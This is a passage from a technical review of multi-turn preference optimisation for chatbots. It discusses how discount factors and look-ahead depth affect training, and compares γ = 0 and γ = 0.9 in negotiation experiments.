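They don't report a discount factor. Their formulas add up later terms without discounting, and their table of settings lists only a λ of 0.95, which controls how the algorithm estimates advantages. In their theory, every conversation has the same number of turns and the verdict comes at the end, so a discount factor would shrink every verdict equally, changing only its weight relative to the penalty. If conversations can end early, discounting would favour short ones.

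The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists several other methods that optimise whole conversations, including multi-turn versions of DPO. These methods are not always better. *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) found that training on whole conversations improved a recommendation chatbot only slightly. Simulating several continuations of each turn required 2,500 conversations and made the chatbot worse, while the paper's own turn-level method needed 500 and did best. However, the whole-conversation methods it tested learned from good examples or from individual labels of good or bad, not from pairwise preferences.

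Some methods set how much future steps count without calling it a discount factor. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) generates several candidate replies, simulates a fixed number of further steps after each, and has a model evaluate the results. Its algorithm takes a look-ahead depth as input but no discount factor. The depth plays a similar role, since steps beyond it can't affect the comparison. In the example, "ask first" can win on the simulated steps alone only if the simulation reaches "full answer". *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) instead adds up the rewards from all turns, giving each turn its own weight. Weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 would be the same as discounting with γ = 0.9.

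*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) states a discount factor and measures its effect. The researchers' chatbots negotiate with another language model and receive a reward only when the negotiation ends. After each round of 400 conversations, the researchers fit a model to predict the discounted return following a reply, assuming the chatbot continues to behave as it does now. They then optimise single replies against this prediction, and repeat the process for four rounds.

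The discount factor of 0.9 is used only in the prediction. The second step treats each reply on its own, as InstructGPT's training did, but this is no longer short-sighted because the score already includes future reward. Knox and colleagues say the same of reward models, except that there the raters have to take the future into account. The predicted return differs from an advantage only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between replies to the same prompt.

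Jiang and colleagues compared this with a version that uses γ = 0 and so gives a reply no credit for a deal reached later. The table shows average returns on new negotiations, for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Negotiation | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a second-hand item | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.70 |
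| Dividing camping supplies | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Terms of a job offer | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project with five disputed issues | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Looking ahead helped in five of the six tasks, but some gaps are small. Each method had three training runs, and only the gap in the last row is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The table uses the best round of each method. After the final round, the gap in the last row reverses (0.55 against 0.51), and the gap for books, hats and balls widens (0.36 against 0.70). A smaller model also did better with γ = 0.9 in five of the six tasks.

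The measure favours γ = 0.9 because it multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each turn after the first. A deal reached in the fifth turn therefore counts for 66% as much as the same deal in the first. The chatbots learned to finish sooner, but their undiscounted rewards also rose in all six tasks, so they were not just settling for quick deals.

These rewards came from the outcomes of negotiations, not from pairwise comparisons, and the researchers tried only two discount factors. Lang and colleagues used comparisons, but they varied only the strength of the penalty and how much they mixed the chatbot with its reference model. Neither study shows how the discount factor affects a chatbot's behaviour when engineers plan across turns with a reward model fitted to comparisons of single replies.
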